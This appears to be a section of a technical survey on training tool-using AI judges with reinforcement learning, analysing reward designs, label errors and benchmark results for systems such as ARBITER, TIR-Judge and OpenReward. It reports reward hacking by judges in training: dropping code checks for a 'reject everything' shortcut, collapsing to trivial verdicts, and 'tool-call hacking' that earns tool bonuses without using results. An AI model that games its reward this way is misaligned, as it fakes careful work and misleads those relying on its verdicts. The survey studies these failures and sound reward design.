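Hidden tests can miss bugs. Deng and colleagues describe two programs that had full marks in USACO, an American programming contest, but failed on inputs from ARBITER. One contained a loop whose number of steps grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical entries, and no official test had a large enough group to expose the problem. ARBITER put all 200,000 entries into one group, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time. The other program used zero to mean "no minimum given", although zero was a legal minimum, and a 14-byte input exposed the mistake.

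Suppose the first program's label remains "correct" and the reward depends only on the verdict. In a group of four rollouts, one finds the slow loop and rejects the program, while the other three find nothing and accept it. The rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1. GRPO gives the rollout that found the bug an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58, which makes the best investigation in the group less likely to happen again. With the right label, the signs would be reversed.

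Random errors do less harm than this suggests. If each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a truly correct verdict earns $1-\varepsilon$ on average and a wrong one earns $\varepsilon$. The difference is

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon.$$

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the correct verdict's average reward is still 0.8 higher than the wrong one's, so training is slower but still favours correct verdicts. But the bugs that tests miss are concentrated in programs whose faults are hard to find, where a long investigation should be useful. If more than half the labels in such a group are wrong, training on it favours a judge that stops early. UOJ-Bench includes 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests but later failed on an input from another user, so labels from the standard tests would have been wrong for all of them.

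Wrong labels can be partly remedied for code, because anyone can run a counterexample without consulting the label. Deng and colleagues add a bonus of 0.10 to ARBITER's reward when it finds a legal input that breaks a program labelled correct. No single input can show that a program the tests failed is actually correct, so they had to prevent those errors in advance. Six of the 39 problems in USACO-Judge allow several valid outputs, and they wrote custom checkers for these because simply comparing outputs with the reference would have failed correct programs.

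Scripts that check the state of an application are sometimes wrong too. In Google's *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues mention audits that found errors in the evaluators of computer-use benchmarks. Like most work in this area, they still treat the official evaluator as correct in their own results on live machines. A judge that opens the right file and contradicts a faulty evaluator is therefore marked wrong. Wang and colleagues guard against unstable labels by testing only on runs whose outcome stayed the same when they re-executed the actor's actions six times. This removes cases where the outcome depends on chance, but it cannot detect a script that is wrong in the same way every time.

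### Where there is no label

Some tasks have no test, known answer or checking script, and no obvious way to construct a worse version of the work. Google's VeriCUA abstains when its evidence doesn't settle the verdict on a live run. This prevents training on unsupported labels but leaves those runs unlabeled. The alternative is to train a judge on cases that someone can check and rely on the skill carrying over to the rest.

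Training a judge on one kind of checkable task improves its verdicts on other kinds to some extent. Wang and colleagues trained a judge with 4 billion parameters only on desktop tasks from OSWorld. Its agreement with the executable outcomes rose by 8.27 points on desktop tasks, 4.00 on phone tasks and 1.25 on web tasks. The phone and web sets have 100 runs each, so the web gain is about one run. Smaller judges improved by 7 points or more on both the phone and web sets, but they started from lower scores.

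There is less evidence for tasks that are harder to check. Xu and colleagues found that TIR-Judge transferred poorly when they trained it only on reasoning problems or only on chat. When trained on the full mixture, it chose correctly in 68.9% of pairs on IFBench, compared with 52.5% for the same 8-billion-parameter model with a code tool and no training. This is the most encouraging result of the group because most of the instruction-following training data had constraints that a program can test, while IFBench has many constraints that no program can test. But IFBench includes both kinds, and the overall score doesn't separate the gains on each. On chat and safety questions, a version trained on the same data without code did slightly better.

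OpenReward's results outside its own pairs are hard to interpret. On RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges, Hu and colleagues report 77.7% for OpenReward and 68.3% for RM-R1, but Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% for what appears to be the same RM-R1 model.

J1 allows a more direct comparison because its benchmark separates responses with checkable answers from pairs in which people voted for the response they preferred. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's score from 65.7% to 72.9% on the checkable part, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on human preferences, although more than three quarters of its training requests came from ordinary chat. The 8-billion-parameter judge gained about 4 points on each part. Human votes may simply be hard to predict, since even DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, agreed with them only 68.0% of the time.

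## Can a reward for the final verdict alone teach a judge to explore?

When every training case has a label, trainers can reward a judge only for correct verdicts. This approach had very different results for two tool-using judges. A small judge of mathematical solutions got better at picking correct answers, but a judge of computer programs almost stopped running code while its training reward went up.

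### Checking a solution from both ends

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to judge step-by-step mathematics solutions in two roles. As the forward agent, the model starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the previous ones. As the backward agent, it starts from the final answer and checks whether that answer meets the problem's conditions. The backward agent should catch solutions that look sound line by line but ignore a condition in the problem.

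Both roles have three stages:

1. **Plan.** The judge splits the solution into claims to check. The prompt forbids it to check any of them yet.
2. **Validate.** The judge works through the claims. It ends each turn with Python code for the system to run, a marker that the current step is finished, or a marker that the whole analysis is over. It can run Python at most three times.
3. **Verdict.** The judge reviews its findings and answers true or false.

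One problem asks for $a+b$, given two quadratics, $3t^2+5t+a$ and $4t^2+bt-2$, whose product equals $12t^4+26t^3-8t^2-16t+6$. The solution expands the product incorrectly and answers 5/2. Acting as the backward agent, the judge saw that this answer depended on the expansion. It expanded the product by hand, then ran a few lines of Python to confirm its result. Two of the solution's coefficients were wrong. The solution's value of $b$, 11/2, also broke the condition $3b+20=26$, so the judge rejected the solution. (The correct answer is −1.)

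For the cold start, Zhang and colleagues had a language model play both roles on solutions already known to be right or wrong. They kept only the investigations that ended in the correct verdict and trained the judge to imitate 15,000 of them. They then trained it with GRPO on another 50,000 samples, with eight rollouts per solution. A correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one −1.

Using +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 doesn't change the advantages, because it doubles both the gap between the rewards for right and wrong verdicts and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

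### How a check earns credit

Zhang and colleagues call this training "proactive exploration", but the reward has no term for exploring. As in the letters case, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful investigation.

A check can still earn credit indirectly. Suppose a judge runs a particular check with probability $q$. It reaches the correct verdict with probability $p_1$ when it runs the check and $p_0$ when it does not. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the judge's expected reward is

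$$J = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0.$$

Now let a single parameter $\theta$ control $q$ through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The slope that training follows is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q)(p_1 - p_0).$$

The sign of $p_1-p_0$ determines whether training makes the check more or less common. The check becomes more common only if rollouts with it end in correct verdicts more often than rollouts without it. The factor $q(1-q)$ affects the speed of this change. It is largest when the judge runs the check half the time, about 25 times smaller when the judge runs it 1% of the time, and zero when the judge never runs it. A cold start helps by raising $q$ before reinforcement learning begins. GRPO rescales the contribution of each case, but it still needs rollouts both with and without the check to compare.

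This kind of credit is imprecise. In the polynomial example, the reward for the correct verdict would reinforce the Python call as much as the hand expansion that had already exposed the mistake. The benefit of checking can also change during training, because the accuracy of the judge's guesses, $p_0$, improves too. If the judge finds an easy way to guess well, a check that used to raise its reward may stop doing so.

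### How much AgentV-RL gained

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge mainly by having it select answers. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 128 solutions to each problem. The judge scored each solution by the probability it assigned to "True", averaged over the two roles, and the researchers counted how often the top-scoring solution was correct.

| Judge | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 |
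|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL, 4B | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 55.4% | 91.5% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 53.8% | 87.6% | 39.7% | 36.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is the trained judge's lead on MATH500 over Skywork, an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score without writing out any reasoning. Even an outcome reward model with 70 billion parameters reached only 55.4%. But the model that Zhang and colleagues started from already scored 72.4% by reasoning in text, without tools or extra training, so the fairer measure of their method is its 6.6-point gain over that model. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores each step of a solution, beat the trained judge on GSM8K, a set of easier problems. The trained judge's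 large lead over the starting model on AIME 2024 comes from five problems out of only 30.

Some of the 6.6 points may come from extra computation. Investigating in both roles takes about 8,300 tokens per solution, compared with 2,600 for the starting model. Zhang and colleagues found that sampling several investigations of the same solution and averaging their scores improves selection. A closer comparison would have the starting model judge each solution about three times.

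Running code accounts for less than half of the gain. Without Python, the judge still scored 77.4% on MATH500, five points above the starting model. Python mattered more on Gaokao2023, where it raised the score from 55.1% to 57.4%. Either role alone did fairly well, and using both worked best but took about twice the compute.

Each stage of training helped as well. With no training, the staged procedure beat the starting model by up to 2.6 points on Gaokao2023. Imitating investigations improved on that, and reinforcement learning improved on it again. (In a comparison of model sizes, the paper labels the 79.0% result as coming from an untrained judge. This is probably a mistake, since the same judge's 57.4% on Gaokao2023 is 5.5 points above the starting model.)

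These results don't show that reinforcement learning made the judge explore more, because Zhang and colleagues report Python calls only for the finished judge and not for the judge before reinforcement learning. The gain could come from better reasoning about the same number of checks. The finished judge averaged only 0.9 calls per solution as the forward agent and 0.7 as the backward agent. The two roles together averaged 1.60 calls when the verdict was correct and 1.34 when it was wrong, and at least half of the wrong verdicts involved no calls. This fits the idea that checks help, but the judge may run code more often on the kinds of problem it judges well.

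The judge also outperformed Qwen3-4B outside mathematics. Its verdicts on LiveCodeBench programs were right 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Qwen3-4B. On answers to 150 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, it scored 66.0%, compared with 40.0%. It used web search for these instead of Python, so some of that gain may come from access to search rather than training.

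### The judge that stopped running code

Deng and colleagues tried a verdict-only reward on the model they used to build ARBITER. (ARBITER's final reward comes mostly from inputs that break a faulty program.) The model could make up to 30 tool calls before submitting a verdict, but it could also submit one immediately.

Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to below one, and the share of rollouts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%.

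The model already explored at the start, when 55% of its rollouts used tools and those rollouts averaged about nine calls each. GRPO therefore had plenty of investigations to compare with guesses, but the investigations still became rarer.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to the labels, since rejecting every program would be right for 85% of the training set, but they say only that the results are "consistent with" this shortcut. A judge that had learned to find bugs by reading the code would also earn more reward with fewer tool calls, although its validation accuracy should then have improved. Counting how often the judge rejected programs during the run would show which explanation is right.

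ARBITER's training setup also disadvantages long investigations. A rollout that reaches its token limit before submitting a verdict receives zero reward, the same as a wrong verdict, while a quick rejection avoids the risk of running out of tokens.

### How good an investigation has to be

Let $f$ be the share of training programs that are faulty. A judge that rejects everything earns an average reward of $f$. Suppose an investigating judge accepts a share $a$ of the correct programs and a share $b$ of the faulty ones. If it rejects the rest, its average reward is

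$$f(1-b) + (1-f)a.$$

This is more than $f$ only when

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

When half the programs are correct and half are faulty, investigating increases the judge's expected reward if the judge accepts correct programs at a higher rate than faulty ones. When 85% are faulty, the acceptance rate for correct programs must be more than 5.7 times the rate for faulty ones.

Deng and colleagues' results for the same model with tools before training give a rough idea of its starting point. On the hard problems in USACO-Judge, it accepted 61% of correct programs and about 21% of faulty ones, a ratio of 2.9. On the easy problems, it accepted 82% and about 6%, a ratio of 13. The figures for faulty programs are derived from the model's reported precision and recall. The table applies these rates to different mixes of programs. It counts rollouts that end without a verdict as rejections,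 which makes the investigating judge look slightly better than it is.

| Share of faulty programs | Reward for rejecting everything | Reward for investigating, hard problems | Reward for investigating, easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 67%, as in USACO-Judge | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 85%, as in ARBITER's training set | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

On hard problems, the same investigations earn 0.20 more reward than rejecting every program when the labels are balanced, but 0.09 less when 85% of the programs are faulty. To match the reward for rejecting everything on the 85% mix while still accepting 61% of correct programs, the judge would have to accept less than 11% of faulty programs, down from 21%. (After training with its final reward, ARBITER accepted about 7%.) These figures are only a guide because the training programs differ from those in USACO-Judge. But many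 of the training programs were near-misses, so they were probably hard to judge too.

The calculation also suggests how the judge could explore at first and then stop. A judge that guesses at random earns 0.50, so investigating initially earns more, even on hard problems. But a judge that rejects with probability $r$ without investigating earns $0.15 + 0.70r$ on the 85% mix, so training also increases $r$. Once $r$ passes about 0.87, guessing earns more than investigating on hard problems. In the earlier notation, $p_0$ then exceeds $p_1$, and training makes checks less common.

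A better policy than rejecting everything is to investigate each program and accept it only when the evidence makes it more likely to be correct than faulty. A judge that did this would earn at least 0.85, as long as it stayed within its token and time limits. But rejecting everything takes no skill, while this policy requires the judge to learn to weigh the evidence well.

GRPO also makes the shortcut hard to unlearn. ARBITER's training used groups of 16 rollouts. If a judge rejects each program with 99% probability, about 85% of its groups are unanimous and provide no update. *RL Tango* (2025) reports a similar collapse in a text-only judge and calls the result "a trivial but locally stable solution".

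### When a verdict-only reward can be enough

Three conditions would make this failure less likely, but the evidence for them comes mostly from judges without tools.

| Condition | What it helps prevent | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | Earning reward by always giving the more common verdict | In text-only judges |
| Varied outcomes within a group | Groups that provide no update | Not separately, though the need follows from GRPO's formula |
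| A cold start that already explores | Having no useful investigations to reinforce | Only indirectly, in a text-only judge |

Balanced labels have the most support. *RL Tango* trains a judge of mathematical solutions alongside the actor that writes them. Most of the actor's early solutions were wrong, and with ordinary GRPO the judge soon called every solution incorrect. *RL Tango* therefore gave the rarer kind of case more weight, making each case's weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases of its kind. On an 85% to 15% split, this would reduce the imbalance from 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. The judge's verdicts then improved steadily, so this partial correction was apparently enough.

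Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, saw the same collapse in a judge trained on labels from majority votes among a model's own answers. The judge ended up rejecting nearly every solution, right or wrong. Their method, which trains on equal numbers of solutions labelled correct and incorrect, avoided the collapse. But it also replaced Proximal Policy Optimization with GRPO, so balancing may not fully explain the improvement. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a judge of scientific answers, uses balanced data as a precaution. For tool-using judges, the missing experiment is to repeat Deng and colleagues' run with equal numbers of correct and faulty programs.

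Balancing the labels removes only one shortcut. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a judge of images, warns that a judge can also earn a verdict-only reward by following "superficial patterns". The telltale details in OpenReward's training pairs could be one such pattern.

Zhang and colleagues took two steps to get varied outcomes. They discarded unanimous groups, as *DAPO* does. They also left questions out of their data if the eight sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, which makes it harder to predict the verdict from the question alone. They did not test either step separately. Computer-use judges may have no group. In Wang and colleagues' *VeriCUA*, the judge gets only one attempt at each final state of the machine, so there is no second rollout to compare with to learn whether a correct verdict needed any checking.

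Evidence on starting behaviour comes from another experiment, in which Pan and colleagues trained one version of their judge to reason before its verdict and another without that extended reasoning. Within 100 training steps, the second version's replies shrank from more than 500 tokens to little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". It was also less accurate than the first throughout training. Pan and colleagues' method uses balanced labels, so balance alone evidently does not stop a judge from dropping its checks.

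A cold start is not sufficient either, because Deng and colleagues' model already used tools in more than half of its rollouts and then stopped using them regularly. It may not always be necessary, since *RL Tango*'s judge had no supervised training before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning without a cold start, so their results do not show whether AgentV-RL needed one.

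*RL Tango* provides the best evidence that a verdict reward can improve the checks themselves. Its judge marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, but it gets no feedback in training on whether those marks are right. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the faulty step, it scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similar model without this training. Its step marks also improved on a simple task of joining the last letters of words, where the correct mark for every step is known.

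Its reward also included a format term, though, which lowered the reward when the judge left out the justification for a step, so the judge could not save effort by skipping checks. AgentV-RL's prompts provide a similar safeguard by taking the judge through planning and validation before it gives a verdict. Deng and colleagues' judge, the only one that stopped checking, could submit a verdict on its first turn. The difference in labels may still explain the different results, but in both successful cases the verdict reward improved checks that another part of the system required.

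## What happens when the reward also scores tool use?

When the reward scores only the verdict, training preserves a check only if it makes correct verdicts more common. Some designers therefore add a tool-use reward, which scores how the judge used its tools. TIR-Judge and OpenReward both give credit for tool use only when the verdict is correct. TIR-Judge loses reward when its code fails or when it runs code needlessly, while OpenReward gains reward when it searches the expected collection of documents.

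### A penalty for faulty code

Xu and colleagues give each TIR-Judge rollout three marks, each 1 or 0. The correctness mark $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label. The format mark $R_f$ is 1 if the verdict and any code appear in the required form. The tool mark $R_t$ is 1 if all the code ran without errors and the judge made no more than three calls. The reward is

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big),$$

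where the term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. In the letters case, where A is the correct verdict, a properly formatted rollout would earn the following.

| What the judge does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses B, with or without working code | 0 |
| Chooses A after running faulty code | 0.1 |
| Chooses A after running clean code | 1 |
| Chooses A without running any code | 1 |

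The last row is a safe inference. On some prompts, the judge must avoid tools to get the format mark. If it lost the tool mark for making no calls, it could never earn more than 0.1 on those prompts.

The reward therefore gives no extra credit for running code. It differs from a verdict-only reward in how it treats code that fails. Suppose a group contains one rollout of each kind in the table. The mean reward is 0.525, and GRPO gives an advantage of +1.00 to the clean code and to the guess, −0.89 to the correct verdict after faulty code, and −1.10 to the wrong verdict. Training therefore discourages a correct verdict with one crash almost as strongly as a wrong verdict. This holds even if the judge read the error message, repaired the program and got the right counts, because it loses the tool mark if a single code block fails.

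Giving full marks for making no calls has backfired elsewhere. *S1-VL* (2026), a model that reasons about scientific images, was trained with such a score and stopped using its tools altogether. Its developers fixed this by adding a bonus for making at least one call and setting the tool score to zero for making none. TIR-Judge evidently kept running code, since it outscored a version trained without code on the tasks where code should help. This is probably because its code made enough verdicts correct to be worth running.

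The tool-use score also has no effect on cases that the judge always gets right, because TIR-Judge's training discards groups in which every verdict is correct. It does so even if half of the rollouts contained crashes and so received a reward of only 0.1.

### The call limit and the rule against needless code

The three-call limit is meant to keep tool use efficient. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code as a judge, its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.4% to 90.1%. Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes made so many tool calls that it hit a cap on turns without finishing properly. The letters need only one call, since a short program can check both the capitals and the O's.

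On safety and general-helpfulness prompts, the judge gets the format mark only if it reaches its verdict without tools. A correct verdict after running code therefore receives a reward of 0.1. These prompts make up 5,000 of the 26,361 training examples, or 19%.

The rule is crude because it depends on the category of the prompt, not on what the user asked. If a user asks for friendly advice in under 100 words, counting the words is a sensible check, but the judge would lose nine tenths of its reward for doing it. The judge may not have to learn which requests need code. Xu and colleagues wrote separate prompts that ask about harmlessness and do not mention Python. If they used these for the safety and helpfulness cases, as the wording suggests, the judge could tell from its instructions whether to write code.

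### What training added

TIR-Judge-Zero is the version trained without examples from a stronger model. The table compares it with Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, on the five parts of PPE Correctness. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the correct response.

| Subject of the responses | Qwen3-8B without code | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
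| Instructions with testable constraints (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |

Without training, access to code raised the PPE average by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on the five other benchmarks of paired responses by 0.6 to 8.8 points. Training then raised the PPE average by 10 points. The gains were largest on tasks where a short program can check the responses, reaching 20 points on IFEval but only 2.5 on GPQA.

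Xu and colleagues conclude that code without training brings either a gain of less than 1% or a loss. Most of their results fit this, but when the 4-billion-parameter model scored one response at a time, code without training raised its accuracy by 5.2 points on RM-Bench and 5.8 on JudgeBench.

Training also reduced the syntax error rate in the judge's code from 4.95% to 1.20%. The tool mark rewards this directly, but the change is too small to explain a 20-point gain on IFEval. Most of the untrained model's code already ran, so its main problem was probably choosing the wrong checks or misusing the results. In the letters case, for example, a program that counts only the O's runs without errors but doesn't check the capitals.

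To measure what code contributes, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code switched off. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety questions. Code was unlikely to help on those questions, since the training rule calls for deciding them in text.

This comparison shows that a trained judge benefits from code, but because it removes the tool rather than the score for tool use, a judge trained with code and a verdict-only reward might have done just as well. TIR-Judge trains mostly on pairs, where always giving the same verdict earns little reward, so it may never have needed protection from the collapse that Deng and colleagues saw.

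You et al. compare TIR-Judge with other published judges and find that only TIR-Judge clearly beats the text-only ones on RM-Bench, with 83.7% against 73.9% for the best text-only judge of similar size. On JudgeBench, they list TIR-Judge at 66.7% and the text-only RM-R1 at 67.7%, and conclude that strong text-only judges match or slightly surpass the agentic ones. But the 66.7% score belongs to a 4-billion-parameter TIR-Judge that rates one response at a time. The 8-billion-parameter version in their other comparisons scored 72.0% on JudgeBench, which would put it first in their table. A larger model can still make up for the lack of a tool, as RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 78.4% on JudgeBench and 83.9% on RM-Bench.

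### Does the judge need a teacher?

Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge in two ways. One version, TIR-Judge-Distill, begins with a cold start from a teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The teacher used code to judge the training cases, and the student learned to imitate about 10,000 of its investigations that ended in the correct verdict. The student then trained with reinforcement learning.

TIR-Judge-Zero makes its own examples:

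1. **Reinforcement.** The starting model trains directly on the reward, with no examples to imitate.
2. **Filtering.** The resulting judge attempts each case four times. Xu and colleagues keep only attempts with a correct verdict, the right format and no code errors, then choose one per case, preferring short attempts or those with few calls.
3. **Supervised training.** A fresh copy of the starting model learns to imitate these attempts.
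4. **More reinforcement.** That copy then trains on the reward, and the loop returns to filtering.

Each cycle starts from a fresh copy, so the old judge's best investigations carry over but its parameters do not. Xu and colleagues ran up to two cycles after the initial reinforcement learning.

These are the average accuracies over their six benchmarks of single scores and paired responses:

| Judge | TIR-Judge-Zero | TIR-Judge-Distill |
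|---|---|---|
| 4B, scoring one response at a time | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| 4B, comparing two responses | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| 8B, scoring one response at a time | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| 8B, comparing two responses | 76.5% | 76.7% |

Training without a teacher worked better for the smaller model and about equally well for the larger one. The teacher seems to help most with instruction following. On IFBench, the larger Distill judge picked the better response in 74.3% of pairs, compared with 68.9% for Zero. Zero did better on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses, scoring 84.1% to Distill's 72.7%.

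The comparison doesn't control for computing time. At 8 billion parameters, Zero had 23 hours of reinforcement learning and Distill had 8.5. Zero cost about $690, roughly twice as much as Distill, even with Distill's teacher fees included. If the smaller models had a similar imbalance, some of Zero's lead there could come from longer training.

Still, the results show that a judge can learn to use code well without a teacher. The first round of reinforcement learning improved the judge a lot, even though it had no examples to imitate yet, while imitating filtered attempts without reinforcement learning helped only modestly.

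The same 4-billion-parameter starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, gave the opposite result in *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025). This judge, unlike TIR-Judge, is given a reference answer to compare with the answer it is judging. It may still need to work out whether a formula and a number are equal, and it can use Python or a unit converter. In preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning alone made the model worse, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its limited skill with tools. They then added a cold start, in which the model learned to imitate 29,339 successful examples of tool use. After this, 76% of its verdicts with tools were correct, and reinforcement learning raised that to 90%.

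They give no figures for the failed attempt, and the projects used different tools, data and rewards, so it is hard to say why it failed when TIR-Judge-Zero succeeded. *Plan Before Search* (2026), which trains search agents rather than judges, offers a plausible explanation. It traces failures of direct reinforcement learning to missing basic skills and finds that a small seed model can supply them, without a stronger teacher. A model may therefore need examples to learn an unfamiliar tool, but none if it already writes working Python. Wang and colleagues' *VeriCUA* trains judges to explore graphical interfaces, starting with investigations by a teacher model, Kimi-K2.6.

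### A bonus for the expected search

Code cannot tell a judge whether a historical or medical claim is true. On the factual part of RewardBench 2, the larger TIR-Judge-Zero scored only 64.8%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4, although it beat Claude on mathematics. Hu and colleagues built OpenReward for long factual answers and gave it three search tools, covering Wikipedia, arXiv papers and the medical literature in PubMed. They trained it on the OpenRM-Lib pairs, in which the better answer is the one written with a source document. Its reward is

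$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}.$$

The verdict score $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the judge picks the labelled answer and 0 otherwise. The sign term is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the judge earns tool credit only when its verdict is correct. The tool score $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for a correct choice of tool and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A wrong verdict therefore earns 0, a correct verdict without the right tool earns 1, and a correct verdict with the right tool earns 1.5.

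Hu and colleagues don't specify how they decide which tool choice is correct. The judge's instructions are to search arXiv for research questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones, and the training questions come from general, scientific and medical sources. The expected tool therefore seems to depend on the type of question. The score doesn't measure whether the query was good or whether the search found anything useful.

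With this reward, unlike TIR-Judge's, the judge can learn to use its tool even from cases where every verdict is correct. If two of four correct rollouts searched as expected and two did not, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. A verdict-only reward would produce no update from this group.

The advantages would be exactly the same with $\lambda = 1$, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. This may be part of the reason that doubling $\lambda$ made little difference when Hu and colleagues compared four versions of the reward:

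| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | Judge avoided searching and became less accurate |
| Tool credit after a correct verdict, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 86.90% accuracy |
| Tool credit after a correct verdict, $\lambda = 1$ | 89.60% accuracy |
| Tool credit whatever the verdict | Judge searched too much |

The difference between the two accuracies was not statistically significant. Elsewhere, the paper reports 91.33% accuracy for the standard version on the same three kinds of question, so a difference of a few points between runs probably means little.

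OpenReward judges pairs, so it could not earn a high reward by rejecting everything, as Deng and colleagues' judge could. It still stopped searching when the reward scored only the verdict, probably because a judge can infer many of the labels from the text alone, as RM-R1's results without search suggested.

Models that solve problems, by contrast, can learn to call tools too often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trained models on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, and found that they called tools increasingly often, beyond what the problems seemed to require. A reward that ignores tool use can therefore lead to too many calls or too few.

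The fourth version in the table shows why Hu and colleagues withhold tool credit after a wrong verdict. Without that condition, the judge could earn reward by searching even when it chose the wrong answer, and it searched excessively in both training and testing. (The paper gives this version's rewards as ranging from −0.5 to 1.5, which doesn't fit a tool score of 0 or 1, so the experiment may have used a slightly different score.)

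OpenReward's advantage shrinks on questions unlike those it trained on. On PandaLM, a benchmark for judging how well models follow instructions, it scored 79.4%, compared with 77.7% for RRM-7B, a text-only judge. On RewardBench it scored 77.7%, just below RRM-7B's 78.5%. RRM-7B had about 15 times as much training data. Hu and colleagues also point out that two other text-only judges, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM, trained on data that overlaps heavily with RewardBench, while OpenReward's data barely does. But Xu and colleagues measured RRM-7B at 82.2% on RewardBench and their own judge at 89.1%. These results give little sign that learning to search made OpenReward a better judge in general, though searching would not help with many of RewardBench's questions.

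### When does a tool call pay?

Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict 75% of the time without tools. The table shows how accurate it must be with tools for tool use to earn more reward on average than judging without them. The calculation for TIR-Judge assumes that 5% of the correct rollouts with code contain an error, which is about the untrained model's rate of syntax errors. The calculation for OpenReward assumes that the judge always chooses the expected search.

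| Reward | Accuracy with tools must exceed |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 75% |
| TIR-Judge | 79% |
| OpenReward | 50% |
| CoSineVerifier | 42% |

TIR-Judge's reward gives a judge slightly less incentive to run code than a verdict-only reward does, and almost none on safety and helpfulness prompts. It suits a judge that already writes code and needs to write it more carefully, but it would not get a judge that had stopped running code to start again.

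OpenReward's bonus is large enough to favor searching even when it makes the judge less accurate. A judge that was right 75% of the time without searching could search, fall to 60%, and still receive a higher reward. Its reward would be higher still if it searched, ignored the results and gave the verdict it had already reached. The bonus keeps the judge from giving up searching, but it also rewards searches the judge doesn't need.

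Feng and colleagues describe CoSineVerifier's tool reward as a bonus of 0.5 for a correct verdict with a tool and a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong verdict without one. Both come on top of 1 for a correct verdict. This looks conditional on the verdict, but let $c$ be 1 for a correct verdict and $u$ be 1 if the judge used a tool, with both 0 otherwise. The reward is then

$$R = 1.5\,c + 0.5\,u - 0.5.$$

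Using a tool adds 0.5 to the reward whether the verdict is right or wrong. The constant at the end has no effect under GRPO, so the judge gets a flat bonus for making any call, much like the version of OpenReward that searched too much. A correct verdict adds three times as much as a call, which may limit the harm. The trained judge scored 91.9% on the hard version of VerifyBench, a test of comparing answers with references, up from 84.1% for its starting model. Its responses averaged only 95 tokens, so it doesn't seem to have become long-winded.

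*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward during training. Its judge examines images and long documents by zooming in on details or retrieving pages. At first, the judge earns credit for trying a tool, so that it explores before it can judge well. Later, it earns the most for a correct verdict in a rollout with at least one successful tool call, but it still earns some credit for trying a tool when its verdict is wrong. The paper describes the extra credit for a correct verdict with a successful call as a reward for tools that contribute to the verdict, but the formula only requires that a call succeed.

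None of these rewards measures whether the judge used what it found. TIR-Judge can run a clean but irrelevant program, and OpenReward can search the right collection but not use the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for cases where a model earns high rewards with answers that do not depend on what its tools return.

One of Hu and colleagues' examples shows how hard this is to detect. OpenReward had to choose between two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. Before searching, it wrote that answer A was more detailed and gave concrete examples. It then searched Wikipedia, found material about Slavic influences that it judged consistent with A, and chose A. Hu and colleagues present this as a success for search, and the verdict did match the label. In training, the search would have earned the full bonus, even though the judge gave the same reason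 for preferring A before and after it.

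## Can a judge be rewarded for the evidence it finds?

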